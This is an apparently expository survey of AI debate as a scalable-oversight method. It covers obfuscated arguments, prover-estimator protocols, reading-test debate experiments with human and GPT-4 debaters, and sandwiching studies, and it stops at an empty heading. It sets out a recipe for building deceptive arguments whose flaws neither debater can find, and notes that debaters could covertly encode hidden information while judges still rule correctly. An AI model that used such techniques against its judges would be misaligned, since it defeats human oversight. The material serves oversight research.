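The researchers hadn't tested this version when they proposed it. It assumes that the partner understands physics and reads the notes much as the debater would, since otherwise their answers may differ for innocent reasons. A commenter on the write-up also pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so a team that expects to lose in front of the judge should issue a challenge even without grounds for suspicion. By December 2020 the researchers had a simpler version in which the partner just answers the question and players have a reason to write clear notes.

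Cross-examination may cause problems when the debaters are AI systems that can actually be copied, and tests with human players would not reveal them. It rewards each debater for agreeing with its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no stable solution and that training on it might produce strange behavior.

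*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a formal version of debate with cross-examination, in which one debater reports a series of probabilities and the other may dispute any of them. Small inaccuracies don't change who wins, so a debater can shade its reports to convey unrelated information, and the amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking against OpenAI's 90 per cent target would not have revealed this, because the judge still gives the right verdict.

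### A flaw that neither debater can find

In one debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the liar, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe and that its water would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault.

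The honest debater could have asked the judge to prefer the perpetual-motion argument. But the protocol is meant to reduce the dispute to one small claim so that the judge doesn't have to weigh two large arguments against each other. To do that, the honest debater must know where the flaw in the other argument is, and in this case she didn't. The liar knew no more than she did, since one person was playing both parts.

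As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question the team had studied. They called these *obfuscated arguments*. Both debaters know that the argument's conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which few of its many steps are bad.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, the enormous number from Barnes's conversation with Filan. The honest debater says that it has prime factors, runs a standard test that confirms this, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The liar picks a number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the liar chooses X so that both look equally doubtful. A debater who could tell which was false at every stage could factor the number.

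The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the liar can say the same about the honest debater's proof. Any step of the proof that the judge checks is correct, but so is almost any step of the liar's argument. Barnes and Christiano thought the physics arguments were harder to tell apart than the proof and the liar's argument in this example, where the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof.

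Their recipe for building one goes roughly like this:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50 per cent likely if it is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough to help your case if the judge accepts it.
3. Argue that the claim is true and that your answer follows from it.
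4. Defend both of these statements in the same way, with new claims.

A version in formal logic shows why the liar's strategy works. Let F be a false statement, and let A be a statement that is equally likely to be true or false. The liar asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false: the second if A is true, and the first if A is false. Nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The liar then splits each assertion in two in the same way, using a new statement like A. Each round doubles the number of assertions and still leaves exactly one false, and the liar doesn't need to know which one it is. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, so a debater who picks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one.

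A judge can't reliably recognise these arguments by their length, because honest arguments can be long too. Two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out had around 30 claims each, with less than half of the structure filled in. A dishonest debater can attack such an argument by saying that each step is only 96 per cent likely. If 30 independent steps all have to hold, the conclusion is then only 29 per cent likely. To be 90 per cent sure of the conclusion, the judge would need to be more than 99.6 per cent sure of every step, which is hard for someone who doesn't know physics.

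Asking whether a debater came to believe the answer the way the argument suggests does not help either, because an honest expert often relies on intuition gained from many similar problems and has to construct a different argument for the layperson.

The evidence that nobody could find the flaws comes mainly from the team's own experience. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find them, and Barnes replied that the team hadn't tested this systematically.

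### Why limits on computing power matter

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time, memory or other resources a computer needs to solve them. The theory of debate treats the judge as a program with little computing time and the debaters as programs that know far more. Researchers ask which problems the judge can settle by listening to the debaters.

The original theoretical result was that debate could settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Cross-examination extended this to NEXP, which includes problems whose answers have astronomically long proofs, provided a program can check each step. In principle, a judge with ten minutes could therefore rely on an argument too long to read in a lifetime.

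These results depend on the honest debater always knowing which part of an argument is wrong. Suppose a calculation of about a million steps contains one mistake. If the honest debater can always point to the half that contains the mistake, 20 rounds of halving lead to the faulty step, and the judge has to check only that step. If the debater has to guess which half in every round, the chance of reaching the faulty step is about one in a million.

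The theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the right half. The team had hoped that real debaters could find it through clever ways of thinking about the problem, but Barnes and Christiano came to regard this as too optimistic. They argued that if the debaters have limited time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough for a debater to write out and for someone to check. The debaters could submit these proofs whole to a program trained to check them as a human would, so there would be little need for a debate.

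A longer argument can be trusted only if its conclusion would survive a few false steps. Such a conclusion is wrong only when many steps are false, so someone who checks steps at random will find a false one. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification that is short enough or robust enough to trust.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gave the first theoretical fix, which kept the limit on length. In its protocol, an honest debater with limited computing power can always win, but the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that people could check. For a large piece of software, they would have to document why every part of the code works.

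*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol designed to avoid writing everything out. It gives the two debaters different jobs. The *prover* makes the argument, and the *estimator* only estimates how likely its parts are to be true.

1. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim.
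3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability is supposedly wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The subclaim becomes the new claim, and the prover breaks it down in turn. The prover gains if the estimator's new figures are inconsistent with the old one in the predicted direction, and loses if they are inconsistent in the other direction.
5. At the end, a human judge decides the last, narrow claim, and the prover's final gain or loss depends on how far off the estimator was.

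Suppose the prover claims that an enormous number is prime, divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and says that every range is empty. The estimator knows that one such factor exists but not where it is, so it gives each range a 90 per cent chance of being empty. The prover can bet that this is too low for a particular range. The bet gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so its average gain is zero. The older protocol rewarded a liar when nobody could find the flaw, but here the prover has to show where the estimator is wrong, so it gains nothing from a flaw hidden from both debaters.

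The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator, however much computing power the estimator has. Second, for every dishonest prover there is an estimator that wins on average over the questions. This estimator doesn't need much more computation than the prover, but only if each claim splits into few subclaims, because the bound on its work contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims.

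A suitable argument has to be *stable*. Suppose that each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong. A step of the argument is ρ-stable if the probability that its conclusion changes is at most ρ times ε, even if the mistakes occur in the worst possible combination. For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of its 30 subclaims, one mistake is enough to overturn it, so ρ is 30.

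The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the estimator must be about as capable as the prover. When a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is but the estimator doesn't, Irving answered that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger prover could use arguments the estimator can't defend against.

Only the honest prover needs stability. If an honest prover has only fragile arguments, the protocol rejects them along with the dishonest ones, so the judge loses some true answers but doesn't accept false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might handle mathematical subclaims separately, with computer-checked proofs. An earlier version of their paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, according to the July 2026 revision.

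*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves the guarantee. In its protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does, and this holds for each question, not only on average. The prover states which subclaims are true. The opponent then either shows that the argument is too fragile or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure.

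Suppose the prover claims that 66 out of 99 papers support a conclusion, when most don't. The prover must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so an opponent who checks one at random will find a false claim about a quarter of the time. If the prover claims only 50 out of 99, the rules forbid the argument, because a single false claim could change the conclusion and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it.

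They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only access to human judgement is through questions and answers. For the 1,024-step argument above, in which every step has to hold, their bound implies that being right 90 per cent of the time requires checking about 820 steps.

Whether training would lead AI systems to play these games well is a separate question. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (one to eight billion parameters) on prover-estimator debates about long reading passages. The models didn't learn, as the provers' subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support and the estimators' figures didn't steadily improve. Guan and Hou didn't test arguments with hidden flaws, and results from models that can't break down a claim sensibly are weak evidence of what stronger models would do.

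### How general the failure is

Irving and others had raised the underlying worry years before the experiments, as Barnes and Christiano acknowledge. The human players showed that the problem comes up in ordinary language, on questions from a popular physics book, without any cryptography. Li and colleagues have since supported this finding with a lower bound, which means that fragile arguments take a lot of work to check under any protocol of the kind theorists have studied. OpenAI's team therefore didn't fail merely because it overlooked a clever rule.

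This failure could well carry over from people to AI systems too, because it requires only an argument too large for either debater to search, not charm, tiredness or a careless judge. Making both debaters more capable doesn't obviously help, because a more capable dishonest debater can build a larger argument.

The theory doesn't show how often the problem would arise in practice, and Barnes has become more cautious about that. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the protocol, she wrote that her recipe might not work for arbitrary claims. Her honest debaters may also have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. But she didn't think the new protocol solved her original examples. It protects the judge from obfuscated lies by also rejecting honest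 arguments that look like them, and she had wanted to know how to tell the two apart. She still hoped for a protocol that could detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw in it quickly.

Later experiments have done little to settle this. In the same discussion, Irving said there was little detailed empirical work on the problem because these experiments lacked power, and he called for better datasets and more studies with people. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to require very high reliability. She argued that an experiment that aims only to beat a baseline needs many examples, so each has to be cheap and shallow. Such an experiment would count as a success if debate raised accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent, even though obfuscated arguments could account for many of the remaining errors. Irving agreed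 that her high standard had distinguished the OpenAI experiments from some later ones.

Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, proposed a dataset that would show how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. The judge would decide whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another, and only the debaters would see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't expose the lie. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau didn't know what independent evidence for that would look like.

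## The same reading test with human debaters and with AI debaters

OpenAI's physics debates had only human players, so they can't show whether AI debaters would have won and lost in the same ways. A reading test allows that comparison. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers used questions from one dataset to run debates about short stories, some with human debaters and some with AI debaters. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge could only skim it or, in the later studies, couldn't see it at all.

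An information gap of this kind is easy to create and the dataset supplies the right answers, so researchers could run hundreds of debates.

### How hiding a story creates an expert

The dataset is called QuALITY, short for "Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!". The debate studies mostly used its science fiction stories, which are about 5,000 words long and come from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books. People who had read a whole story wrote multiple-choice questions about it, with wrong answers meant to be tempting. Other people then tried the questions, some with unlimited time to read the story and others with 45 seconds. A question counts as hard if most of the readers with 45 seconds got it wrong and the readers with unlimited time got it right.

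For each debate, experimenters keep the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and each debater defends one. The stories are obscure fiction, so outside knowledge rarely helps the judge.

One question is about the main concern of an alien ship carrying human passengers. The right answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if a passenger arrives damaged. The dishonest side argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The honest side replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

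No quotation can prove that something is missing from a text. But a judge can reason that the dishonest debater, who can read the story, would have quoted any mention of bounty hunters.

The task suits a comparison between people and AI systems because both can get the same advantage over the judge without having to be cleverer than the judge. A person reads the story for half an hour, and a model has it in its input.

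### When the judge can skim the story

In the earliest of these studies, debate didn't help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to argue for answers. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was right and 50 cents if it was wrong.

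The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds with the full story. On some questions they saw only the story, on others they also saw the writers' quotations, and on others both the quotations and the arguments. Quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments didn't improve it further. Depending on how the team had chosen the wrong option, accuracy was 63 to 70 per cent with the story alone, 72 to 74 per cent with quotations, and 68 to 72 per cent with quotations and arguments. Of the 91 workers who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments or stopped using them after finding them misleading.

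Nobody in this experiment replied to anyone else, so the liar's mistakes went unchallenged. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of written rebuttals. They also kept only the better-performing half of 32 trial judges and allowed five minutes for each judgement.

The arguments still didn't help. After reading the rebuttals, judges were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent, and abstained on the rest. Judges who had the story and quotations but no arguments were right 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.5 per cent. The difference isn't statistically significant. Arguments also didn't help when the team changed the scoring to make abstaining the best choice for judges who were less than 75 per cent sure. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out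 of 10 on average, so bad writing doesn't seem to explain the result.

These results are weak evidence about judges who can't check the story. A judge with five minutes can look for the relevant scene, and may learn more from it than from two debaters, one of whom is paid to mislead. The experiments tested whether arguments help a judge who can already skim the story and read quotations from it. They also had no consultancy arm, so we can't tell from them whether two opposing debaters are better than one.

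### Student debaters and GPT-4

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely from the judges. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with experience in Jewish legal argument.

A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The interface highlighted real quotations so the judge knew they were word for word. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. In consultancy, a single player had twice the space and defended the right answer half the time. Liars often took longer to write their speeches, so the judge saw the debaters' speeches only once both were finished. This removed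 one of the "tells" that Irving and Askell had warned about.

Judges competed for the best average score, which was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50 per cent scores −1. One who continues twice and gives the right answer 90 per cent scores about −0.25, but one who gives the wrong answer 90 per cent scores about −3.4. The penalty for continuing had a further purpose. In an endless debate, the debaters could eventually quote the whole story, and the information gap would disappear.

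The team ran the same protocols with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in place of the human players, and kept human judges. With human players, judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. With GPT-4, they were right in 78 per cent of 87 debates and 80 per cent of 76 consultancies. Debate therefore had a ten-point advantage over consultancy with human players but none with GPT-4.

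One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for dishonest GPT-4 consultants. Judges were wrong more often, in 26 per cent of sessions, when GPT-4 was defending the right answer. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. It seldom engaged with its opponent, and 35 per cent of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3 per cent for people.

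If the researchers had tested only GPT-4, they might have concluded that an opponent adds nothing. The human players showed that consultancy had looked safe because GPT-4 was an incompetent consultant. In this test, people were better stand-ins for a future system than GPT-4 was.

Michael and colleagues inferred that greater skill makes debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Their figures fit that account, but the evidence is weak. Neither the rise in debate accuracy nor the fall in consultancy accuracy from GPT-4 to human players is statistically significant. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 12 points larger with people than with GPT-4, but at these sample sizes the margin of error is about 16 points either way. The comparison also wasn't fully controlled, because the team introduced consultancy in June 2023 and AI debaters in July, by which time the mix of participants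 had changed. Human debate's advantage over human consultancy was still statistically significant, but barely, after the researchers allowed for differences between judges.

### Better AI debaters and two kinds of judge

Later in 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported debates in which models filled every role. Its *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a game that researchers had simplified because debaters in earlier attempts lost track of the argument over several rounds. Two Claude 2 debaters each wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Software marked which quotations were genuine, and a judge model that couldn't see the story picked an answer.

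On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge was right 73.1 per cent of the time, rising to 77.7 per cent after Anthropic had trained both debater and judge. A judge model that saw only the question and the two answers scored about 67 per cent, so the debates added between 6 and 11 points. That baseline is high for a judge that hasn't been shown the story. The model may have seen some of the stories in its training data, a risk that Michael and colleagues point out for any AI judge on this task. Anthropic didn't test consultancy or use human judges.

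Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran the fullest version of the test with AI debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a newer model than Michael and colleagues had tested. To make its arguments more persuasive, they had it write 16 drafts of each, and another copy of the model, without access to the story, chose the draft most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, software checked the quotations, and debates and consultancies had the same total length.

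The team trained 30 people as judges and kept 21 of them, who made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 78 per cent with consultancy. In a separate test without a transcript, human judges scored 60 per cent. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds did not change their accuracy. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was 76 per cent with debate, 54 per cent with consultancy and 48 per cent without a transcript.

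Consultancy looks almost useless with the model judge, in large part because the judge accepted too many wrong answers. Julian Michael said in a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this judge sided with the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. If, for example, the consultant argued for right and wrong answers equally often, and the judge accepted 94 per cent of the right ones and 86 per cent of the wrong ones, it would side with the consultant in 90 per cent of sessions but choose correctly in only 54 per cent. A judge that accepted fewer wrong answers would have narrowed the 22-point gap between debate and consultancy, so the ten-point gap with human judges is a better guide to how much an opposing debater improves accuracy.

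### Which results can be compared

| Study | Who argued | Turns for each side | Judge's access to the story | Quotations | Who judged | Correct judgements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Freelance writers | 1, with no rebuttal | 90 seconds with the full text | Copied from the story | 194 online workers | Arguments and quotations 68–72; quotations only 72–74; story only 63–70 |
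| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers | 2 | 5 minutes with the full text | Copied from the story | 16 selected freelancers | Arguments and quotations 72; quotations only 75 (abstentions count as not correct) |
| Michael and colleagues, human players | Mostly competitive student debaters | Judge decides; average 2.7 | Quotations only | Marked as genuine | People from the same group | Debate 84; consultancy 74 |
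| Michael and colleagues, AI players | GPT-4 | Judge decides; average 3.8 | Quotations only | Marked as genuine | People from the same group | Debate 78; consultancy 80 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | 1, with no rebuttal | Quotations only | Checked by software | A model based on Claude 2 | Debate 73, or 78 after training; no debate 67 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | 3 | Quotations only | Checked by software | 21 trained workers | Debate 88; consultancy 78; no transcript 60 |
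| Khan and colleagues, model judge | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | 3 | Quotations only | Checked by software | GPT-4-Turbo | Debate 76; consultancy 54; no transcript 48 |

The safest comparisons are between protocols within a single row. Comparing human players with GPT-4 in the study by Michael and colleagues is also reasonable, because the rules and the pool of judges were the same, though the problem of timing remains. Human judges can also reasonably be compared with GPT-4-Turbo judges on Khan and colleagues' debates.

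Any of several differences between the two studies could account for the four points between 84 and 88 per cent, so the results don't show that AI debaters had overtaken the students. Khan and colleagues selected their questions more strictly and removed the judges who performed worst in a trial. Their debates also had a fixed length, while the students' judges could stop whenever they liked and often stopped too early.

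Comparing the two-turn study's 72 per cent with the student debates' 84 per cent is no better. The later experiment changed the number of turns, the questions, the judge's access to the story and the judge's option to abstain. Michael and colleagues say their accuracy figures aren't comparable with those of Parrish and colleagues.

### What carried over from people to models

The main finding, debate's advantage over consultancy, did carry over to AI debaters. When the judges were human and could not see the story, and the players were reasonably skilled, the advantage was ten points both with student debaters and with GPT-4-Turbo. The exact match is a coincidence, given the sample sizes and the differences in design.

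The causes of failure were also similar in the two studies. Both teams read through the sessions in which judges chose the wrong answer. The honest debater had left out important evidence in 46 per cent of the students' failed debates, and had chosen poor quotations in 67 per cent of the failed debates between AI systems. Consultancy usually failed because the judge couldn't get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52 per cent of failed consultancies with human players and 74 per cent with AI players. The percentages from the student study are based on only about two dozen failures for each protocol.

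These causes suggest that a more skilled honest debater would leave out less evidence, while a more skilled dishonest consultant would hide more. To test this, Khan and colleagues ranked 20 AI debaters by how often they won. The more persuasive debaters gained more from defending the right answer than from defending the wrong one, and the judge was more accurate when copies of them debated each other. In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Those tests used a model judge, but human judges also did worse on debates between two weaker AI debaters. Michael and colleagues had guessed at the same pattern after comparing people with GPT-4.

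The support isn't unanimous. Anthropic tested whether judges became more accurate as its debaters grew stronger and saw no strong effect. Michael's talk reports that the upward trend for debate held in later work with a better-calibrated judge, published as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). There is some further reason to worry about players without an opponent. An experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth gave language models a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders.

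How well judges' confidence matched their accuracy varied between the studies and between kinds of judge. In the student study, judges who were at least 95 per cent sure after a debate were right only 88 per cent of the time. Khan and colleagues' human judges were underconfident after debates, while GPT-4-Turbo, acting as a judge, was overconfident. It also favoured longer arguments and sometimes relied on quotations that the software had marked as unverified. A rule such as "accept only confident verdicts" would therefore need to be tested separately with each kind of judge.

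None of these studies shows how well debate works against the best possible liar. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there might be a dishonest strategy their students failed to find or gave up on too soon. The AI debaters were limited in a different way, because developers had trained them to be helpful and honest. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, which leads to a correct verdict without providing evidence about the protocol. They chose tempting wrong answers partly to prevent this.

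### What a quotation can't settle

The case for transfer is strong only for an information gap. The judge in these experiments read English as well as the debaters did and could follow the plot once someone supplied the relevant lines. A judge who is less skilled than the debaters may have all the material and still not understand it.

In the reading task, very little text was enough to close the gap. The students' debates revealed on average 3.5 per cent of a story, or fewer than 1,000 characters of text. If the question is whether a character knew about a plot before boarding a ship, the honest debater can quote the sentence in which the character learns of it. The interface confirms that the quotation is genuine, and the judge needs no special training to draw the conclusion.

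In physics, a quotation can be genuine and still support a false conclusion. When Barnes played the liar in the debate about water squirting from two pipes, she relied on Bernoulli's principle. She could have quoted it accurately from a textbook, and software would have marked the quotation as verified. The principle was correct, but she misapplied it, and finding the mistake takes an understanding of fluids that the judge doesn't have. Debaters who quote enough of a story eventually tell the judge everything they know about it, but quoting more of the textbook wouldn't give the judge that understanding of fluids.

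*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defends hiding the story from the judge because this forces the judge to decide only by the quality of the arguments. But the evidence suggests that quotations help judges more than arguments do. Khan and colleagues gave a model judge debates with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. The judge did best with quotations only, because free argument made it easier to defend a wrong answer. Most of their human judges said that they relied mainly on quotations. Quotations, but not arguments, had also helped the workers in the one-turn study.

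Quotations alone don't explain debate's advantage over consultancy, however. Human consultants quoted more of the story than human debaters did, yet their judges were less accurate. An opponent helps by quoting the lines that a liar would rather leave out. This benefit should extend to other questions that depend on a large body of records. But it is a benefit in finding evidence, and an AI system that reasons better than its supervisor poses a further problem.

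Obfuscated arguments are also unlikely in debates about a hidden story. Such an argument has a flaw that neither debater can find, but a debater who has read a 5,000-word story can usually find the line that contradicts a false claim about it. Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but they note that OpenAI's debates had harder questions and no quotations to ground them. Their experience is therefore weak evidence that such arguments are rare in general.

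Even in these stories, some right answers were hard to support with quotations. Khan and colleagues found this problem in 26 per cent of failed debates, and in 14 per cent the right answer required large inferences beyond the text. They don't report how common such questions were among the successful debates, so we can't tell from these figures whether debates on them fail more often. Michael and colleagues expect a larger problem with knowledge that comes from many examples, such as an expert's trained intuition or a speaker's sense of a language. An AI system may have a great deal of such knowledge without a passage it can quote to support it.

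The choice of task also matters, because Khan and colleagues turned to hidden stories after debate had failed elsewhere. They had tried GPT-4 debaters with a weaker judge, Claude 2, on exam-style questions with nothing hidden, and the debates didn't improve the judge's answers. They suspected that the judge was too weak to weigh the arguments. The debaters also often gave up on wrong answers that they couldn't make plausible. The ten-point advantage therefore comes from a favourable task, though these failures don't show that debate can't bridge a skill gap.

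Later results are mixed when no text is hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate's benefits are smaller or less reliable when the judge is a weaker model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested a form of debate on programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. It beat consultancy for three of five pairs of models.

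Human judges have done better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1 per cent of the time after a debate and 60.0 per cent after a consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues also found that debate helped people on unfamiliar scientific topics and consultancy didn't. AI systems did all the arguing in both experiments, so neither can show whether human debaters would be good stand-ins for them.

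## Novices supervising a model that experts can check

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021. The stand-in here is the supervisor, a novice who oversees a real model. Cotra's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time. GPT-3 had learned a lot about illnesses and remedies, and could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it had been trained to continue text the way people on the internet would, so a question about symptoms might get the answer a random forum user would give. As practice for supervising systems with more knowledge than any person, Cotra wanted researchers to work out how people with less medical knowledge than the model could draw out its knowledge, and how they could tell when they had succeeded.

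### What novices may use

In Cotra's version, researchers first train a model with demonstrations and feedback from experts. They then try to train a model that performs as well using only people who lack that expertise. For example, people who can't program might train a coding model, or people who speak only one of two languages might train a translation model.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the three parties:

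- The experts have all the knowledge they need to judge the work. They stay out of the supervision and score the result at the end of each round.
- The model has most of the knowledge that the task requires, but doesn't reliably use it as people want.
- The novices understand the task and make an honest effort, but they can't do it reliably or check the model's work without help.

Novices may question the model, retrain it, compare its answers, divide the task among themselves or train other models to assist them. They may not take any help from experts, including anything experts have already written. In the medical example, they would have to get sound advice from the model without asking a doctor or opening a medical textbook. The ban is this strict because future supervisors won't have textbooks covering information that only an AI system has.

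The novices adjust the model until they are convinced that it works. The experts then compare it with a model trained under their own supervision, and the researchers use the experts' verdict to improve the method before starting again. The goal is for the novices to eventually succeed on the first attempt, because no expert will be able to judge a system that outperforms every expert.

Repeating the cycle makes it more likely that a useless method will pass by chance. If researchers test 20 useless methods, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. A method that emerges from many rounds therefore needs a new trial on a task that was not used to develop it.

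### Choosing a task

Cotra asked for "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or writing stories, where nobody can write down a formula for success. The board game Go doesn't qualify, because a program can count who won. A researcher who liked the proposal followed it with four criteria for a good project:

- *A trustworthy measure of success.* Experts, or some other source of right answers, must be able to score the result.
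- *A model that can outperform the novices.* Researchers can arrange this with an information gap, which may need only a time limit, or with a skill gap.
- *Room for improvement.* Ordinary methods, such as training on the novices' ratings, must fall well short of the best possible result. They should fall short mainly because they reward the wrong thing, and ideally a larger model trained in the same way would do no better.
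- *A natural plan.* There should be a simple method that the researchers expect to work.

The criteria are hard to meet together. Their author applied them to a project in which a model answers questions about a long document while each novice sees only a snippet of about 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). The project scored five out of five for the measure, because people who read the whole document can check the answers, and four for the plan. It scored three for the model, because the model's advantage came only from an artificial limit on the novices. It scored two for room to improve, because a model trained on short documents might handle long ones nearly as well without special supervision.

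### Anthropic's exam and reading tests

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran the first experiment of this kind, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first, MMLU, draws largely on practice papers for school, university and professional exams, many of which require specialist knowledge. The second, QuALITY, is the reading test from the debate studies. Participants had the full story but only five minutes per question, too little time to read 5,000 words.

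The team relaxed Cotra's design in several ways. Participants could talk to the model but couldn't retrain it, and published answer keys replaced the experts. The software also revealed the right answer after each question so that participants could see which of their strategies worked. Nobody could provide such answers when supervising a superhuman system. Participants seem to have learned little from this feedback, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 per cent on average between the first and second halves of the work.

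Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. They answered 100 questions with help from the model, then a different 100 without it. This order was cautious because any benefit from practice would raise the unaided scores and make the model look less helpful. The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. Participants could clear the conversation whenever they suspected the model was stuck on a mistake.

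The team left one person out of the results for each task. The person left out of the exam questions scored 84 per cent unaided, while the others averaged 57. On the stories, the figures were 89 and 49. Both people beat the model, so they weren't novices in the required sense. Leaving them out also made it harder to observe cases in which the model's help is useless.

| Who answered | Exam questions (% correct) | Timed stories (% correct) |
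|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57 | 49 |
| Four people alone, by weighted vote | 66 | 50 |
| Model, asked directly | 57 | 59 |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 66 | 67 |
| One person with the model | 75 | 77 |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78 | 86 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90 | 94 |

The best prompting method had the model write out its reasoning 20 times and answer from the version that a scoring model rated highest. A person working with the model beat this by about ten points on both tasks. The lead on the exam questions is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were selected, because the margin of error would be about eight points even if the four participants' answers to each question counted as one. But with only four people per task, a different group might have done noticeably worse. The expert score for the exam questions is also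 only a guess about how a committee of specialists would do.

Participants thought they had learned to cross-examine the model. On exam questions, they asked it for individual facts before asking for an answer. They also asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation between questions, and watched for inconsistencies. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked it up in the text.

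Participants became more confident as their accuracy rose, and on the exam questions they became overconfident. Their average confidence increased from 54 to 80 per cent, but they were right only 75 per cent of the time. The weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent on 84 exam questions and was wrong on about one in five of them. Bowman and colleagues don't consider the method good enough for high-stakes use or for more capable systems.

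### A rule that raises accuracy without catching errors

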